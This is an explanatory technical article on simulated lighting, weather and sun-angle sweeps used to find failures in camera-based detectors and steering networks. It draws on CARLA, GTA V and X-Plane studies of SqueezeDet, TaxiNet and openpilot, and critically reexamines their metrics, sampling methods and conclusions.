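# Lighting, weather and time-of-day sweeps that expose camera detector failures in driving simulators

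## How a lighting and weather sweep is built

A driving simulator is a program that moves virtual vehicles through a virtual town and draws the image that a camera on one of them would record. Engineers use it to test driving software without putting a car on the road. The tester controls the lighting, weather and traffic, so the same camera can view the same parked car at noon, at dusk, in rain and in fog. A lighting and weather sweep is a set of simulated runs in which the tester systematically varies chosen lighting or weather settings and keeps the rest of the scene fixed or controlled. The software under test is usually a detector, a neural network that finds objects in a camera image, and the sweep produces a record of the settings under which it misses objects.

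Road tests can't change the lighting or weather while keeping everything else the same. Traffic is different at dusk, people drive differently in rain, and testers can't repeat a foggy drive with only the fog removed. Researchers have therefore run sweeps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine, in the commercial video game GTA V, and in the flight simulator X-Plane.

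Lighting and weather sweeps grew out of two older methods, fuzz testing and falsification. Fuzz testing, from software engineering, feeds a program many varied inputs to find one that breaks it. Falsification, from control engineering, searches for inputs that make a system violate a written requirement, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combined both in one toolkit for systems that contain neural networks. It searches over descriptions of the scene rather than individual pixels, because an image has millions of pixel values and very few combinations of them look like a road. A scene has perhaps a few dozen settings that a person can name, so every failure comes with a readable list of the conditions that produced it.

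### Scoring a miss

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box (four pixel coordinates), a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester compares this box with the true box supplied by the simulator, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels square and the detected box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Testers commonly count a hit when the IoU is at least 0.5 and the class is correct. A true box without a hit is a miss, and a detected box that matches no true box is a false alarm.

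The tester discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that match a true object, and recall is the share of true objects that those boxes match.

| Confidence of the box | Hits a car? | Precision with the threshold here | Recall with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
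| 0.45 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.15 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision summarizes the table in one number. Each hit raises recall by a quarter, so the tester multiplies the precision at each hit by a quarter and adds the results, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. The car that the detector missed adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each class. If pedestrians in the same images score 0.49, the mAP over the two classes is 0.59. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU requirements.

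The choice of metric can decide whether a sweep finds anything. If fog lowers the fourth box's confidence from 0.45 to 0.18, recall falls from 3/4 to 2/4 at a threshold of 0.2 but stays at 2/4 at a threshold of 0.5. Average precision doesn't change either, because it depends only on the order of the boxes, which stays the same. The mAP therefore doesn't show that a car whose software brakes only for boxes above 0.2 would no longer brake for this obstacle.

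*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a CARLA experiment that deliberately gave the car under test a fault, a very high detection threshold. The failure rate jumped, most of all in runs with a high setting for rainwater on the road, where the camera image was already noisy. A sweep measures a detector together with its threshold, so a result reported without the threshold is hard to interpret.

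### The settings a tester can change

CARLA's *Python API reference* gives the following ranges, and CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, the source file behind them, sets the same limits.

| Setting | Range | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sun altitude | −90° to 90° | the sun's angle above the horizon; negative values put it below |
| Sun azimuth | 0° to 360° | the sun's compass direction, counted from an arbitrary zero |
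| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | the sky, from clear to fully covered |
| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | falling rain |
| Precipitation deposits | 0 to 100 | puddles, which always form in the same places |
| Wetness | 0 to 100 | how wet the road looks |
| Fog density | 0 to 100 | how thick the fog is; the number is not a visibility distance |
| Fog distance | 0 metres upward | how far from the camera the fog starts |
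| Fog falloff | 0 upward | how closely the fog hugs the ground |
| Wind intensity | 0 to 100 | the slant of the rain and the movement of leaves |

The renderer, the part of the simulator that computes the camera image, uses its own approximations to turn these numbers into pixels. Each setting acts independently, so precipitation at 100 gives heavy rain on a dry road unless the tester also raises the puddle and wetness settings. This helps isolate the cause of a failure, but it also allows weather that never occurs, such as a downpour from a cloudless sky.

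Weather changes in CARLA are purely visual and don't affect the physics, according to its tutorial *1st. World and client*. A simulated car brakes as well in a storm as on a dry day, so a tester who cares about stopping distance has to work out the effect of a wet road separately. When the sun's altitude falls below 0°, the horizon, the simulator enters night mode and the street lamps come on automatically. A sweep that crosses 0° therefore changes both the sun and the street lamps. Vehicle lights stay off until a script turns them on, and if the script doesn't, the night runs show unlit cars.

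Default settings can also change what a sweep tests. If a script creates a weather object without setting the sun's altitude, the altitude defaults to 0° according to the Python reference but 75° according to the source file. CARLA's *Customizing maps* also describes a default weather for each map. Someone who sets only the fog may therefore be testing fog at sunset. A comment in CARLA's source file *Weather.h* describes a worse problem in the Unreal Engine 5 version, where the sun and fog stay frozen at the state saved in the map unless a particular function call pushes new weather to the sky. A sweep run in that state would score the same picture repeatedly under different labels, and the detector would appear unaffected by weather. Checking a few of the images before trusting the scores would help catch this.

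GTA V gives the tester coarser control, through a named weather type, such as rain or fog, and a clock. A weather type changes the clouds, the light and the road surface together, and the clock moves the sun's altitude and azimuth together along one path. A failure at 18:00 could come from dim light or from the sun shining into the lens, and the tester cannot tell which by changing the clock alone. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) names control over objects and weather as the main feature that sets CARLA apart from GTA V. CARLA also has named presets, seven weather states at noon and the same seven at sunset, and a sweep that uses only these has much the same limitation.

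### Running the sweep

The procedure itself is short.

1. Fix the scene and the path: the road, the target object, the camera's position on the car, the speed. CARLA has a recorder that can replay an earlier run, so the other traffic can follow the same course each time.
2. Set the conditions, including every weather value that the sweep does not vary.
3. Render the images. By default CARLA runs asynchronously and with a variable time step. In its synchronous mode the simulator waits for the test script before it computes the next frame, which makes it much easier to pair each image with the object positions of the same moment.
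4. Run the detector on the images, with the same weights and the same threshold throughout.
5. Score the detections against the ground truth, meaning the true boxes from the simulator.
6. Store each score next to the settings that produced it, and look for the ranges where the failures gather.

The ground truth in step 5 comes from the three-dimensional box that CARLA puts around every object. CARLA's tutorial *Bounding boxes* shows how to project the corners of that box into the image and use the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them as the edges of the two-dimensional true box. The tutorial's script does not check whether one object blocks the view of another, so a car completely hidden behind a lorry still gets a true box and counts as a miss. In a sweep with a fixed scene, this error lowers the scores by roughly the same amount in every condition, so it does not create a false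 weather effect. Fog is harder to handle because the true box remains even when the fog hides the car completely. The score alone does not show whether the detector missed a faint car or there was no visible car to detect.

Distance has to stay fixed because it changes the size of the target. The tutorial computes the focal length in pixels as

f = w / (2 tan(FOV / 2)),

where w is the width of the image and FOV the horizontal field of view. An image 800 pixels wide with a 90° field of view gives f = 400. A car 1.8 metres wide then spans 400 × 1.8 / 20 = 36 pixels at 20 metres and 18 pixels at 40. If the foggy runs happen to catch the car farther away, the sweep blames the fog for what the smaller image did. CARLA's fog distance makes matters worse, since a car nearer than the start of the fog is hardly fogged at all, whatever the density. A half-hidden object is harder to detect in any weather,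 so occlusion needs the same care. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, kept the speed, the road and the driving direction constant in their CARLA runs and treated occlusion as a factor in its own right, with its own levels.

The effect of sun azimuth on an image depends on the difference between the azimuth and the camera's heading. At an azimuth of 120°, a camera that faces 120° looks towards the sun, and if the sun is low it may record lens flare and the shaded side of every car. A camera that faces 300° has the sun behind it and sees the sunlit side of the cars. On a curved road, the difference changes as the car moves. CARLA measures azimuth from an arbitrary north, so the careful way to relate it to camera heading is to render a low sun and turn the camera until the sun is in the middle of the frame. A failure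 reported at "azimuth 120" without a heading cannot be compared with other runs, even one on another street of the same town.

### Choosing which settings to run

The plan with the fewest runs varies one factor at a time from a baseline, such as a clear noon. Five factors at three levels each then take 11 runs, one for the baseline and two for the other levels of each factor. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports similar CARLA experiments, each with a single pedestrian type for the whole town and a single type or severity of weather, so that a drop in the score has one candidate cause. Varying one factor at a time does not test combinations. A detector may work in dense fog at noon and in clear air with a low sun but fail in dense fog with a low sun, which none of the 11 runs would include.

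A full grid runs every combination of factor levels. Five factors need 3⁵ = 243 runs at three levels each, 3,125 at five levels, and 100,000 at ten. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single driving simulation in CARLA can take a minute or more. At one minute each, 243 runs take about four hours and 100,000 take 69 days. Published grids therefore tend to be coarse. Vassilev and colleagues combined 243 weather settings with four states of occlusion, for 972 conditions.

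A coarse grid can miss the conditions in which a detector fails. The sun altitudes in that grid are −10°, 23.33° and 56.67°, so it has no image with the sun just above the horizon. The azimuths are 0°, 120° and 240°. A quarter of all possible road headings are more than 45° from all three, and on those headings a forward-facing camera with a 90° field of view never has the sun in frame. Repeating runs at the same grid points would not fill these gaps. Any three-level grid over cloudiness and precipitation that starts at zero also uses two of every nine runs on rain from a cloudless sky.

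Plotting the results can also hide failures. A two-factor heat map of a 243-run grid has nine cells, each averaging 27 runs. A failure that occurs only at a particular value of a third factor can disappear in that average.

Random sampling draws a new value for every setting in each run. With 243 random runs, the tester tries 243 different sun altitudes instead of three, so the runs usually hit a narrow failure band in a single factor. They can still miss a failure region that is narrow in two factors at once. For example, a detector might fail only when the sun is between 2° and 8° high and within 15° of the camera's heading. That region covers 1/30 of the altitude range and 1/12 of the azimuth range, or 1/360 of all sun positions. The chance that 243 random runs all miss it is (1 − 1/360)²⁴³, about 51%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 1,080 runs.

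Two refinements spread the points more evenly. One is to divide each setting into bins and steer the runs to cover every bin, roughly as *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* does. The other is to use the Halton sequence, a fixed list of numbers that keeps splitting the largest gaps. Sun altitude could start with 0°, −45°, 45°, −67.5° and 22.5°, while azimuth follows a second sequence based on thirds, starting with 120°, 240°, 40° and 160°. The tester can stop at any point and still have an even spread, unlike with a half-finished grid. Dreossi and colleagues found Halton sampling effective for falsification.

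Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. The best-documented tools for it are VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, and Scenic, a programming language in which the tester describes a scene and gives a probability distribution for each value left open. Scenic's interface to CARLA offers the same weather settings as CARLA itself. Scenic generates concrete scenes, the simulator runs them, a monitor scores them, and VerifAI uses the scores to choose where to sample next. VerifAI records the failures in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per setting, so the tester can see which values recur. One early test, which varied positions, colours and driving parameters but not the light, revealed that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange.

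The simplest guided sampler in VerifAI, called cross-entropy, cuts the range of each setting into equal buckets and draws more often from buckets that have produced failures. Its weakness is that it can settle on the first failure region it meets, a failure region being a connected range of settings in which the detector fails much more often than elsewhere. Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler that also rewards unexplored buckets. After t runs it gives bucket j the value

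Q = μ + √(2 ln t / T),

where μ is the share of failures found in the bucket so far and T the number of visits to it, and it samples next from the bucket with the highest Q. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 failures in 20 visits has Q = 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. A bucket with no failures in only two visits has Q = 0 + 2.15, so the sampler goes there first.

The comparison of the samplers covered seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, with 30 minutes of search for each. A failure occurred when the centres of two vehicles came within five metres of each other. The new sampler found more failures than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its failures were more varied than those of cross-entropy. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the samplers would rank the same way for missed detections under changing light.

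Guided search can also struggle to find failures that depend on a combination of settings, because it tallies results for each setting separately. If a detector fails with a low sun in clear air and with a high sun in dense fog, but works in the other two combinations, every bucket shows about the same failure rate and the tallies don't show where to search. Viswanadha and colleagues leave handling settings jointly to future work. The search also needs a graded score, such as the confidence on the target object, because a plain pass or fail gives it no direction until the first failure turns up. The share of failures in a guided search doesn't measure how common failures are, because the sampler targets them. To bound the probability of an unsafe run, the same researchers used only their Halton samples, as an approximation to random ones.

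## Sampling the hour and the weather in GTA V and X-Plane

The simplest test compares a detector's results on images made in good and bad conditions. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, did this in GTA V with SqueezeDet, a compact convolutional network that finds cars in road images. They wrote four scene descriptions, for one, two, three and four cars in view, with each car facing within 10° of the road's direction. They generated 1,000 training images and 50 test images from each description, or 4,000 and 200 in total. The weather followed a default distribution in which rain is less common than sunshine.

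The researchers then made two special test sets from the same descriptions, one fixed at noon in sunny weather and the other at midnight in rain. They don't give an image count for either.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General, 200 images | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The extended edition of *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeats these figures. Both editions conclude that the network does better on bright days than on rainy nights, which is true of precision. Recall hardly changed, and it was slightly higher at midnight in the rain than on the general test set. If each special set held 500 cars, as the general one does, the 1.5-point gap in recall between noon and midnight would be seven or eight cars, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

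The bad conditions mostly added false alarms. The published percentages are averages over images, but treating them as if they came from one pool of cars gives a rough idea of scale. For every 100 real cars, the detector produced about 16 false boxes at noon and 35 in the midnight rain, while it missed about 6 and 7 cars. A misplaced box counts as a false alarm and also leaves its car unmatched, which lowers recall. Recall barely changed, so most of the extra boxes must be second boxes on cars the detector had already found, or boxes where there was no car. In an extreme case elsewhere in the paper, the same network reported a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, as three cars, giving that image 100% recall and 33.3% precision. A vehicle that brakes for every box would brake needlessly more often on these rainy nights, but it would miss only slightly more cars.

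The test can't show whether the darkness or the rain caused the extra boxes, because both changed at once. A dry midnight set and a rainy noon set would have separated the two effects. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, which fits the default weather distribution, but they didn't test this by adding more.

### Searching random scenes for rules

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) also tested SqueezeDet in GTA V, but they varied the conditions at random and looked for patterns in the failures afterwards. They trained the network on 10,000 images from various parts of the game's map, then tested it in four traffic scenarios. Each scenario fixed the camera's position and heading but varied the weather and the models, colours and positions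 of the other cars. The weather could be any of the game's 14 types, including fog, rain, thunder, smog and blizzard. The clock could be set to any time, but all four scenario programs restricted it to between 6:00 and 18:00, so these results don't cover the night.

For each scenario, the researchers generated 950 images to extract rules from and another 950 to test them on. Each set averages about 68 images per weather type, and fewer than six per combination of weather type and hour.

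An image counted as correct if its F1 score exceeded 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and in terms of counts it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cars found with an IoU above 0.5, FP the number of false boxes and FN the number of cars missed. The threshold of 0.8 means different things in different scenarios. With one car in view, any error fails the image, since one car found plus one false box gives 2/3. With three cars, missing one gives exactly 0.8, which also fails. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still pass with 6/7, or 0.86. Scenario 4 has four cars and the lowest failure rate, and some of its passing images may contain a missed car. Kim and colleagues describe a failure to detect two particular cars in that scenario as potentially safety-critical, yet an image in which the detector missed only one of them would count as correct.

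Kim and colleagues then tried two methods of turning the 950 labelled images into a readable rule. The first, a decision tree, splits the images on whichever setting best separates successes from failures, such as a distance above or below 11.3 metres, then splits each group again. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a rule. The second method starts from a single image and searches for an anchor, a small set of the image's conditions that keeps the result the same when everything else varies. Finding an anchor takes many trials, and rendering an image for each would have been slow, so the researchers trained a second model, a random forest, to predict success or failure from the settings alone and used its predictions to search for anchors.

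They ran each method in two versions. One used only the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The other divided those labels more finely, according to which neurons were active in one of SqueezeDet's middle layers. This made four candidate methods per scenario.

The rules for failure had very low recall on the 950 test images, and some identified none of the failures. The researchers therefore wrote each rule into the scenario program, generated 500 new images that satisfied it, and measured how often the detector failed on them. The table gives the best failure rule for each scenario.

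| Scenario | Conditions in the failure rule | Failure rate without the rule | Failure rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car intrudes across a traffic island | Car within 8.84 m, in a certain range of positions, of the model Pranger | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another at a T-junction | Hour 7.5 or later, any weather except "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
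| 3. Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead | Hour 8.00 or earlier, "neutral" weather, first car's heading at most 218.08°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. The nearest car cuts in while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | Three particular car models and three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The best rules for Scenarios 1 and 4 contain no lighting or weather condition, and neither do the corresponding rules for success. In Scenario 1, the detector did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away and badly when it was close, even though a closer car looks larger in the image and should be easier to detect. In Scenario 4, the car models and colours gave the best rules. The researchers chose the most precise rule in each case, so fog or a low sun may still have had some effect. But the sample included blizzards, fog and dawn, and other conditions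 separated success from failure better.

### The sunrise scenario

Kim and colleagues chose the location for Scenario 3 so that the sun would rise in front of the camera and cause glare. Three cars, one behind another, merge into the camera car's lane. The detector failed on 38.3% of the original images and 83.4% of the 500 images generated under the rule in the table. The difference between these rates does not necessarily measure the effect of glare on the detector.

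Chance can't account for the 45-point increase, because a rate of 83.4% on 500 images has a standard error of less than two percentage points. But the researchers tested the rule's four conditions only together. They published no run that kept the early hour and neutral weather but changed the heading and colour, and none that put the same cars in the same positions at noon. Either run would show how much of the increase came from the light. The colour condition selects cars with little red in their paint and the heading condition selects certain viewing angles of the first car, and each could raise the failure rate at any time of day.

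The hour doesn't isolate glare either, because before 8:00 the light is also dim and the shadows are long. Evening images could have served as a control, because the sun would be low again but behind the camera. If the same cars caused as many failures at 17:30 as at 6:30, dim light would explain the failures better than glare. The researchers' sample included images up to 18:00, but they don't report this comparison.

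If glare is the cause, it is odd that the rule specifies neutral weather, because GTA V also has "clear" and "extrasunny" weather, in which the sun should dazzle the camera at least as much. The condition may come from the anchor method, which builds a rule from one image and would include neutral weather if that image had it. The rule therefore doesn't show whether the detector fails just as often at a clear sunrise.

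Scenario 3's best rule for success requires a red value of at least 74.5 for the first car and a heading of at least 220.3°, and it raises the success rate from 61.7% to 79.4%. It has no condition on the hour or the weather. If the detector had failed on most images from before 8:00, excluding that period should have produced a more precise rule, but none of the four methods found one. This suggests that the early hour alone made only a modest difference, though a rule search on 950 images could have missed such a rule.

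Even if glare caused every failure under the failure rule, it would explain few of the failures in this scenario. The hours from 6:00 to 8:00 are a sixth of the sampled day, and neutral weather is one of 14 types, so the two coincide in one scene out of 84, or 1.2%. Since 38.3% of all scenes failed, at most about 3% of the failures happened in neutral weather before 8:00, and the heading and colour conditions lower that share further. Kim and colleagues report 89.8% coverage for this rule and describe it as a proportion of the original feature space, but it can't be the share of sampled scenes that satisfy the rule.

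### Shared conditions and stray pedestrians

In Scenario 2, the rules for failure and success both include an hour of 7.5 or later and any weather except neutral, so the failure rule read alone could be mistaken for a finding about light and weather. The rules differ in the distance to the nearer car, which is less than 11.3 metres for failure and at least 11.3 metres for success, and the success rule adds a list of eight car models. Distance is a plausible cause because the nearer car hides more of the car behind it when it is close to the camera.

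Both rules came from the same decision-tree method, which used the neuron patterns. They are probably two paths through one tree that share their upper branches and separate at the split on distance. The shared conditions hold in 81% of the sampled scenes, so they explain little about why the detector failed, although those scenes must have differed in some way from the remaining 19% for the tree to split on these conditions.

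In Scenario 2, GTA V also placed pedestrians close to the camera, although the scenario program contained none, and SqueezeDet often labelled them as cars. With two cars in view, one such false box gives an F1 score of exactly 0.8 and fails the image. The game offers no way to remove the pedestrians or get their positions, so the failures they cause look like effects of the weather and hour the program had drawn. If the game puts more people on the street at some hours, the hour could appear to predict failures that the light did not cause. Kim and colleagues suspect that the pedestrians are why the anchor method, which found the best failure rules in the other three scenarios, did worse than the decision trees in this one. They planned to move to a simulator that gives full control over the scene, such as CARLA.

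### An aircraft on a runway

TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The network depends on a camera in daylight, as a car's detector does, but it isn't a detector itself because it draws no boxes. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane, using Scenic to describe the conditions and VerifAI to run the tests.

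Each 30-second run started at a random simulated time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs were dry, under any of six cloud types. The rest had rain set between 25% and 100%, because X-Plane seemed to draw none below about 25%, and used only cloud types that could produce rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, pointed up to 30° away from it, and up to 2,000 metres down the runway. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance until the end.

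VerifAI's graded score for a run is called robustness. Under the standard definition, its value for this requirement is

ρ = max (0 ≤ t ≤ 10) min (t ≤ s ≤ 30) [1.5 − d(s)],

where d(s) is the distance from the centreline in metres after s seconds. The formula picks the most favourable moment in the first 10 seconds and then takes the worst position from that moment on. An aircraft that settles half a metre from the line scores 1.0, and one that never comes closer than 4 metres scores −2.5 at best. Any positive score is a pass.

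TaxiNet passed 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. To find which component was responsible, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's two estimates. The aircraft then passed every time, so the network's wrong estimates from the images had caused all the failures.

These totals include failures unrelated to light. Another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 metres, and the centreline and edge markings disappear there. Aircraft that started near the crossing veered off, with a median score of about −30, which puts them more than 30 metres from the line. Starting at a steep angle or far from the centreline also led to failures. The crossing may account for much of the 9.1% in particular.

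### Early light and afternoon shadows

Fremont and colleagues plotted the score of each run against the time of day and drew the median for every half hour. TaxiNet passed almost all its runs in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. Separate curves for different cloud types showed that the effect of clouds reversed during the day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under stratus.

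The researchers attribute the early failures to dim light. They didn't test this directly, for example by brightening the morning images, but the cloud results support it, since stratus clouds make a dim morning darker. When they retrained the network on the same number of images, this time sampled from the test conditions, the system passed 82% of its runs, and its performance no longer varied with the hour under any cloud type. The early-morning images must have contained enough detail to steer by, so the original network probably couldn't use that detail because it had seen too few such images in training.

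The failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain. Between 2 and 3 pm with no clouds, the system did badly even though the runway was bright and sharp in the image. Brightness couldn't be the reason, because the system did very well at noon, the brightest time. When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under clouds.

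The researchers tested the idea with new runs at times drawn from a Halton sequence, with no clouds and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They ran the experiment once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The score's strong fluctuations through the afternoon disappeared when the shadows were off. This is much stronger evidence than the sunrise rule from GTA V, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and kept the hour, the sun and the aircraft's position the same. The switch removes every shadow in the scene, so the result is evidence about shadows in general, but the aircraft's own shadow is the one that moves across the image at those hours.

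The time of day matters here only because it determines where the aircraft's shadow falls. A forward-facing camera sees the shadow when the sun is behind the aircraft, which would happen at a different time on a runway with a different heading. A result such as "TaxiNet fails at 2 pm" therefore applies to one runway.

### The same runway at night

The tests by Kim and colleagues and by Fremont and colleagues both end at 6 pm. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) compares TaxiNet's heading estimates on a bright and a dark set of images. The estimates were correct for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. If both sets were the same size, pooling them would give an accuracy of about 73%, which is far from the accuracy in either condition. The researchers therefore model the system's behaviour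 in bright and dark conditions separately when they calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

Some parts of a runway are no more dangerous at night, even though accuracy is lower in the dark. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) compared the morning with 9 pm in X-Plane for a TaxiNet network that steers a simulated Cessna at 5 metres per second. For each time of day, they looked for every starting position and heading from which the aircraft would leave the runway, defined as being 10 metres or more from the centreline.

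Simulating a run from every starting point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The steering command depends only on the current image, and at a given hour the image depends only on the aircraft's position and heading, so the researchers calculated the commands over a grid instead. The grid had about a million points, with 101 values each for distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading. X-Plane rendered one image per point, and the network and controller computed the steering command from it. A numerical method then worked backwards from the runway's edges and marked every state that leads there. The whole calculation took about six and a half hours. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) later applied this kind of analysis to morning, evening and night, each under a clear and an overcast sky.

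At 110 metres along the runway, the dangerous region was larger in the morning than at night. The network had misidentified a painted strip at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered towards it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip in the morning images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on course. At night, the strip was too dark to cause this error. They also took the night image from one of these positions and brightened only the strip, in steps, by blending in its morning appearance. The network's error in estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline grew as the strip got brighter.

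The effect of the hour was reversed at 190 metres, only 80 metres from the other location. An aircraft that started near the left edge completed its run in the morning but left the runway at night, because the centreline was too dark for the network to detect.

The marking failure is also hard to find by sampling because it occurs from only a few starting positions. A random search by Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 simulations on average to find it once.

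## Sun angle and fog against openpilot in CARLA

Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver supervises. Its vision model, a neural network called Supercombo, uses a sequence of camera images to estimate the path the car should follow and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) fed this model CARLA images with hundreds of sun positions and fog densities. They also connected the software to a real car on rollers to see whether a bad estimate led to late braking.

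The researchers scored Supercombo on its distance estimates rather than on bounding boxes, the usual test for a detector. If the model finds a vehicle but places it too far away, that counts as an error because the car then brakes too late.

### A real car, a simulated car and a replayed path

In the most realistic set-up, a 2019 Toyota RAV4 stood on a dynamometer, a machine with rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A mechanical link between the axles kept all four wheels at the same speed, since a mismatch would have triggered faults in the car's safety systems. A laptop ran both CARLA and openpilot. Openpilot received CARLA's images and sent steering, throttle and brake commands to the RAV4. The measured wheel speeds and steering angle then determined how the virtual car moved.

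The second set-up replaced the RAV4 with a car simulated by CARLA's own physics. The third had no controller. The virtual car followed a recorded path regardless of the vision model's estimates, which the researchers logged.

| Set-up | What moves the virtual car | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The real RAV4's wheels and steering | Distance estimates and real braking |
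| Software-in-the-loop | CARLA's physics | Distance estimates and simulated braking |
| Model-in-the-loop | A recorded path | Distance estimates only |

The main test placed a stopped vehicle 125 metres ahead. The car accelerated from rest to 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), and the run ended when it stopped or hit the vehicle. In a second test, the car followed a vehicle travelling at 30 mph, and openpilot tried to keep a gap of about 22 metres.

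The researchers ran both tests in a clear evening, a clear night with headlights on, the heaviest rain with a fog density of 15, and glare with the sun 10° above the horizon and directly over the vehicle ahead. The vehicle ahead was either a black Tesla Model S or a Ford ambulance with reflective markings. The stopping test also included a clear noon, but only with the ambulance, which made nine combinations of light, weather and vehicle. The RAV4 drove each of these nine combinations five times.

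### The detection ratio

Beck and colleagues measured the vision model's error with the detection ratio, the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the true distance. They averaged it over each run:

mean ratio = (1/n) Σ (d̂ₜ / dₜ),

where d̂ₜ is the estimated distance at time t, dₜ the true distance, and n the number of samples, at 20 per second. For the stopping test, they left out the last 10 metres, where even a small error produces a large ratio.

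A ratio above 1 means the model overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Suppose a car travels at 13.4 metres per second, and its controller starts to brake when stopping within the estimated distance would take a deceleration of 2 m/s², which happens at an estimated 45 metres. If the ratio is 1.5, the vehicle ahead is actually 30 metres away, and the car has to brake at 3 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

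| Detection ratio | True distance when braking starts | Deceleration needed from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 45 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 30 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 | 22 m | 4.0 m/s² |

Openpilot's planner is more elaborate than this. It keeps recalculating and can brake harder when the estimate improves, but it can't recover the distance the car has already covered.

Errors can also cancel out in the mean. A model that underestimates the distance early in the approach and overestimates it later may have a mean ratio of 1, even though it brakes too late.

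To measure how close the car came to a crash, the researchers used the minimum time to collision, the lowest value during the run of

TTC = d / v,

where d is the distance to the stopped vehicle and v the car's speed. If the other vehicle is moving, v is the difference between the two speeds. At 40 metres and 13.4 metres per second, the TTC is 3.0 seconds. For a car that brakes steadily at 3 m/s², a minimum of 1.8 seconds means that it stops 5 metres short, and a minimum of 0.8 seconds means that it stops 1 metre short.

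The paper prints this formula upside down, as v / d. That version would give every car that stopped safely a minimum of zero, because its final speed is zero. Beck and colleagues treat a value near zero as a collision, so their results must come from the usual formula.

### Glare was safest and night was worst

Many of the RAV4's stopping runs ended in a collision or near-collision. Openpilot braked most weakly at night behind the black sedan, and these runs ended in collisions even though both vehicles had their headlights on.

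This danger barely showed in the simulation. The simulated car responded to openpilot's commands more sharply than the RAV4 did, which probably let it stop in time even when the commands came late. A sweep that uses only CARLA's physics could therefore miss a failure that would cause a crash in a real car. Beck and colleagues don't separate the effects of the RAV4's brakes, electronics and weight.

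The rig could have added some delay, since one laptop drew the images, ran openpilot and sent the commands. A human driver who watched CARLA's images and used the RAV4's own pedals stopped with a larger margin than openpilot. This shows that the car could stop in time on the rollers, but the driver's braking didn't pass through the laptop, and the driver was tested only in clear weather.

The vehicle ahead also made a large difference. The model overestimated the distance to the black sedan more consistently than the distance to the ambulance. The black car's low contrast at night may explain this, but the ambulance also differs in size, shape and markings. Runs with a pale sedan and a black van would help separate the effect of colour from that of size.

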